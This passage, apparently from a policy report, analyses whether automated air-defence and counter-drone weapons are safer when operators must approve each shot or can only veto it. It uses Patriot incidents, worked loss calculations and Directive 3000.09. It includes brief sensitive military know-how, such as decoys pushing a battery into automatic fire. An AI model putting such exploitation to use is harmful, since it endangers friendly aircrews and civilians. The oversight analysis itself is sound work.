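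The veto group's good awareness of the situation may not carry over to a battery either. Participants in that group did not have to fire the weapons, but they still had to plan routes, avoid threats and answer questions for the whole half hour. A Patriot operator in automatic mode mostly watches, and may do so for 12 hours or more. Missile crews are better trained than the participants but work much longer shifts, so the drone experiments do not show whether crews would do better or worse with a veto than the participants did.

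A direct test would use trained crews in an air defence simulator, keep the screens and tracks the same, and change only what happens when the operator does nothing. The researchers would have to count both missiles that got through and friendly aircraft shot down, because counting only one would favour one of the modes. The number of crews needed depends on the size of the effect. If crews failed to veto half of the wrong shots under exception and approved a fifth of them under consent, about 36 crews in each mode would be enough, with one wrong recommendation per crew. Giving each crew more wrong recommendations would reduce that number, but crews would start looking for errors after the first one.

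## Rules and designs that combine approval and veto

A force can require approval for some shots and rely on a veto for others, or switch between the two as a battle develops. Every such combination needs a rule for which shots require approval and which go ahead unless vetoed, and that rule can also go wrong.

### A different mode for each kind of threat

In 2003, Patriot crews could apparently leave the system in automatic mode for ballistic missiles while approving shots at aircraft themselves. This division makes sense because ballistic missiles leave crews little time to decide and few friendly objects fly like them, while aircraft usually leave more time and are more often friendly.

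The weakness is that the computer's classification decides which mode applies. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery. The computer correctly classifies 995 as aircraft but labels 20 of those hostile, and it mistakes the other 5 for ballistic missiles. Suppose also that operators refuse 70 percent of wrong shots when they must approve them, and veto half when the system fires unless vetoed. The middle column shows the average losses. The last column shows the losses if the crew believes the computer never mistakes an aircraft for a ballistic missile, and so stops none of those five shots in either mode.

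| Mode | Friendly aircraft lost | Lost if the crew never doubts a "missile" |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for everything | 7.5 | 11 |
| Approval for aircraft, veto for ballistic missiles | 8.5 | 11 |
| Veto for everything | 12.5 | 15 |

The split mode is nearly as safe for friendly aircraft as full approval and still fires at real ballistic missiles without waiting for approval. But the last column shows that a crew that trusts the classification too much loses more friendly aircraft in every mode.

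A battery could reduce this risk by firing automatically only when a second radar at another site also tracks the object. This rule would probably have prevented the launch that destroyed the F/A-18, because interference at one radar produced the false track. However, the battery would then need approval to fire at any real missile that only one radar could track.

A split mode also requires the operator to remember two defaults. If the operator does nothing for a minute during a mixed raid, the system fires at the missiles but lets the drones through.

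### Limits of place and time

A commander can also limit automatic fire to a zone. Suppose the battery guarding the airfield needs approval to fire at any track more than 15 kilometres away but fires by itself at hostile tracks inside that line. Track 41 appears at 30 kilometres. The computer has a shot ready after 20 seconds, the track crosses the line after 60, and after 80 it is too late to launch. If the operator does nothing, the battery holds its shot for 40 seconds and fires when the track crosses the line.

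If the operator never responds, this is still management by exception, but with a veto window of 40 seconds instead of ten. The longer window can leave the battery no time for a second shot. With a ten-second countdown, the interceptor would launch 30 seconds after the track appeared, and the crew would know by about the 50-second mark whether it had missed. With the zone, the crew would find out at about 80 seconds, just as the last chance to launch passed.

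Zones also fail the pilots who most need protection. A pilot with a damaged aircraft and no working radio or transponder may take the shortest way home, straight through the automatic zone.

Time limits guard against a different mistake, leaving automatic fire on after the danger has passed. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. In the second case, a weapon managed by exception switches to management by consent.

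The fallback can take effect during a raid. If automatic fire expires after 30 minutes and a raid arrives in the 29th, the battery will soon stop firing at missiles unless somebody notices. A warning before the setting expires and a button to renew it would help, but a crew that renews it every half hour all night may start pressing the button out of habit.

### Approving several targets at once

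An operator who needs 15 seconds to judge each of eight approaching drones needs two minutes for all of them, but approving them as a group might take 20 seconds. Under Directive 3000.09, group approval counts as human selection of targets if the group is discrete, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not if it is a general class, such as every aircraft of a certain model. The operator can therefore select those eight drones together, but approving "any drone tonight" would switch on an autonomous weapon. An Aegis doctrine statement also describes a class rather than a discrete group.

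Group approval applies one decision to several tracks, though the case for firing may be weaker for some than for others. If each track in a group of eight has an independent 2 percent chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is about 15 percent. An operator who is comfortable with a 2 percent risk on a single shot may not realize how much higher the risk is for the group.

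The group can also change after the operator approves it. A friendly drone may fly into the formation, or the radar may lose two tracks and swap their numbers when it finds them again. The system could limit the approval to a fixed list of tracks and require new approval for any track that joins later or that the radar loses for more than a few seconds. In a dense swarm, the repeated approvals might bring back much of the work that group approval saved.

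The directive also lets a semi-autonomous weapon choose when to fire, as long as the operator chooses the target. An operator can therefore approve a shot a minute before launch. The information may change in that minute, so the approval is safer if the operator can still withdraw it.

### Switching to a veto when the load rises

Another option is to work by consent until the crew can't keep up. In the earlier example, one operator could judge four slow missiles in the 64 seconds available, so a commander might order the battery to switch to automatic mode whenever more than four tracks are waiting. The crew would keep its approval step in small attacks and still have protection against a large raid.

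But the switch would come when the operators were busiest and least likely to notice it. Others may not know when a person makes the switch, as happened with the tactical director in 2003, and nobody may know if the computer makes it. The battery would also switch back and forth if the count hovered between four and five, unless the system returned to consent only when the count fell well below the threshold, say to two.

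An enemy could also exploit the rule, for example by using twenty cheap decoys to push a battery into automatic just as friendly fighters were returning. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the US defence secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would prevent foreign manipulation designed to cause friendly fire. A switch that depends on the number of tracks is an obvious target for such manipulation. False tracks and friendly aircraft with broken transponders would also add to the count.

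A narrower rule avoids some of these problems. With ten tracks approaching, the battery could require consent for all of them at first, and fire without it only at those the operator had not reached when time ran out. As with any veto, the operator would do best to review the most doubtful tracks first. The display would have to show which tracks the battery was about to fire at without a review.

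Somebody also has to switch the battery back to consent after a raid. Friendly fighters often return then, so leaving the battery in automatic for another hour puts them at greater risk when automatic fire is least needed. It would be safer if the battery reverted to consent on its own after a few quiet minutes, though a second wave might catch the crew unprepared.

### Approval from a higher headquarters

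After the two shootdowns in 2003, the US Air Force took engagement authority away from Patriot units and gave it to a higher headquarters. A higher headquarters may know where friendly aircraft are and can compare data from several radars, which the isolated crew that shot down the Tornado could not do. If that crew had needed the Air Force's permission and been unable to reach headquarters, it would have held fire.

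The disadvantage is delay. Suppose, with invented times, that a ballistic missile leaves 53 seconds for the decision. The battery takes 15 seconds to judge the track and 10 to pass on the request, and headquarters takes another 15 to judge it and 10 to reply, which leaves 3 seconds to spare. If a second missile arrives at the same time and one officer at headquarters handles both requests in turn, the second reply comes 12 seconds too late. This example shows why Hawley thought the order was impractical against ballistic missiles.

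The Defense Science Board recommended a more "man-in-the-loop" Patriot, a remedy that concerned the crew's own part in each engagement, while the Air Force's order took the decision away from the crew. The two remedies can work against each other, because a crew that only forwards requests gets less practice at judging tracks. According to Hawley, the Army also added oversight to Patriot's chain of engagement decisions but did not substantially lengthen crews' training.

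Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot. That was almost ten years ago, and commanders may have changed the arrangement since, especially for units facing frequent missile attacks. As a compromise, headquarters could release authority for ballistic missiles in advance and keep it for aircraft. This would save time, but it would again depend on the computer telling the two apart.

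The Integrated Battle Command System, the Army's newer command network for sharing radar data, could ease the problem. If headquarters already has the track on its own screen, the battery doesn't need to describe it, which might save the 10 seconds for the request. Several radars watching the same object should also expose some false tracks. But if a wrong label enters the network, the battery and headquarters may both see it, and the second approval is then no longer an independent check. A commander could use the network with approval or with a veto, so it doesn't determine which should be the default.

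### What Directive 3000.09 permits

The directive separates semi-autonomous weapons from operator-supervised autonomous ones by whether an operator or the system selects the target. A supervising operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the definition sets no minimum time to do so.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Most air defence does not need the review because local defence is exempt.

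| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Operator selects every target or specific group, and the weapon has no autonomous mode | No |
| Fires at objects unless vetoed, to defend a staffed base or crewed ship against time-critical or saturation attacks | No |
| Fires at objects unless vetoed, to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels | No |
| Fires at people unless vetoed | Yes |
| Uses lethal force against targets it selects, with no operator able to step in | Yes |

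A weapon with both modes counts as autonomous even if its crew rarely uses the automatic mode. It must undergo the review unless that mode fits one of the exemptions.

The local-defence exemption covers only "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons that select people, but it requires senior review for them. Limiting the exemption to materiel does little to protect pilots, because an aircraft is equipment whether or not somebody is inside, so a system that mistakes a friendly jet for a missile is still aiming at materiel.

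Some of the exemption's limits are also unclear. It mentions installations with personnel but not cities, which air defences often protect. It applies to weapons meant to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks, and this arguably covers a gun left in automatic mode when no attack is under way. The directive therefore offers little guidance on when a crew should return to management by consent.

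Its rules for displays and controls are more useful. Trained operators must be able to tell which actions they have to perform and which the system will, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The standby arrangement that led to the loss of the F/A-18 would violate a strict reading of these rules. A label next to the launcher switch reading "launcher will fire when ready" might have prevented the shot.

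The directive is quite permissive. When the 2023 version came out, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive by 3 September and annual reviews after that. Twenty days after the deadline, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the two-stage senior review as current. This suggests, though only indirectly, that no replacement was public by then.

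The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor them and take corrective action. A veto could meet that definition, so a new directive based on it would not necessarily require more approval. Gallego's letter warned that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. CSIS wants the update to treat software that selects targets and directs other weapons as an autonomous weapon itself. In air defence, the directive could then cover the command network as well as the launcher.

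Congress may also set rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill on 10 June that stresses human judgment but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill does not explain what human judgment would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It would require the Pentagon to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. These reports would be valuable, but they might well leave out the wrong shots that operators stopped in time.

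Allied policies are similarly open. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" as one of three formulations that Australia's coalition partners use. Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and allows this to be real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. A Patriot crew with a veto could satisfy either the American or the British policy, and perhaps an Aegis captain who activates a well-tested rule could too. The British wording is more explicit that judgment in advance can be enough.

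### Counter-drone weapons

The Pentagon is trying to field counter-drone weapons faster. In a memorandum of 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). He aims to speed up safety reviews and permission to use radio frequencies, and to cut the time for approving tested systems from months to days or weeks. These changes concern permission to field a weapon, and Vincent's account mentions no rule on whether an operator must approve each shot.

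Under the 2023 directive, a counter-drone weapon that guards a staffed base can be set to fire on approval or to fire unless vetoed, and neither mode requires senior review. Outsiders have little way to find out which mode a particular base uses. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

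The best setting probably depends on what else is in the air. Hegseth's memorandum covers bases and critical infrastructure inside the United States, where hobby drones and civilian helicopters fly. Suppose that 10 percent of the unreviewed tracks near a base are hostile drones, 0.1 percent are helicopters with people aboard and the rest are hobby drones. Suppose also that losing a hobby drone counts as a loss of 1, a hostile drone hitting the base as 100 and losing a helicopter as 10,000. If every shot hits, the average loss per track is 10 when the base holds fire and 10.9 when it fires, so consent is slightly better.

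If the weapon can reliably exclude anything large enough to carry a person, the calculated loss from firing falls to about 0.9, and management by exception is much better than management by consent. A base could then fire automatically at small, slow objects and require approval for everything else. The calculation leaves out where the bullets or debris land, which matters a lot near a town. It also assumes the base is under attack, and on an ordinary day far fewer than 10 percent of tracks would be hostile.

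### Whether a veto is meaningful human control

A growing number of states and campaign groups want to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Much of the debate is about "meaningful human control", and the two sides disagree about whether a person who can only stop a shot has such control.

Those who think a veto can be enough point out that people choose the mode, the zone and the rules before the countdown starts. Work's standard would count these decisions if they led directly to the attack. A veto can also work if there is time to use it, as it mostly did in the 2005 drone experiment. Against the fastest missiles, requiring approval may leave a ship with no defence, which is hard to justify to the people on board.

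Critics such as Bode and Watts reply that the right to stop a shot is of little use to operators who have no fair chance of recognizing that the shot is wrong. Hawley reaches a similar view from experience. American air defences have long had to operate under "positive human control", but he writes that nobody ever clearly defined the term and that the requirement had little effect on how the Army built or used them. He calls it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and he is no longer sure what adequate training for the job would be.

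A nominal veto can also shift blame onto someone who had little control. If the tactical director in 2003 had no realistic chance of recognizing the mistake before the interceptor hit, the main effect of the abort button was that the director could be reprimanded for not using it.

The critics are right about very short veto windows, but their argument applies equally to approval. An operator who approves every shot within five seconds has less influence than one who uses a 40-second veto window to check each track. The number of wrong shots a crew stops is therefore a better measure of control than the name of the mode.

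A force could measure this by planting friendly tracks in realistic exercises, without warning, and counting how many the crew stops before launch. It would need many planted tracks, because a crew that stopped all 30 shots in a test could still have a true failure rate of almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The result might also not last. Wood and Hamilton warn that small changes in an AI model's training can shift its behaviour in ways that are hard to understand. After an update, a crew that had learned to catch the old version's mistakes might be looking for the wrong ones.
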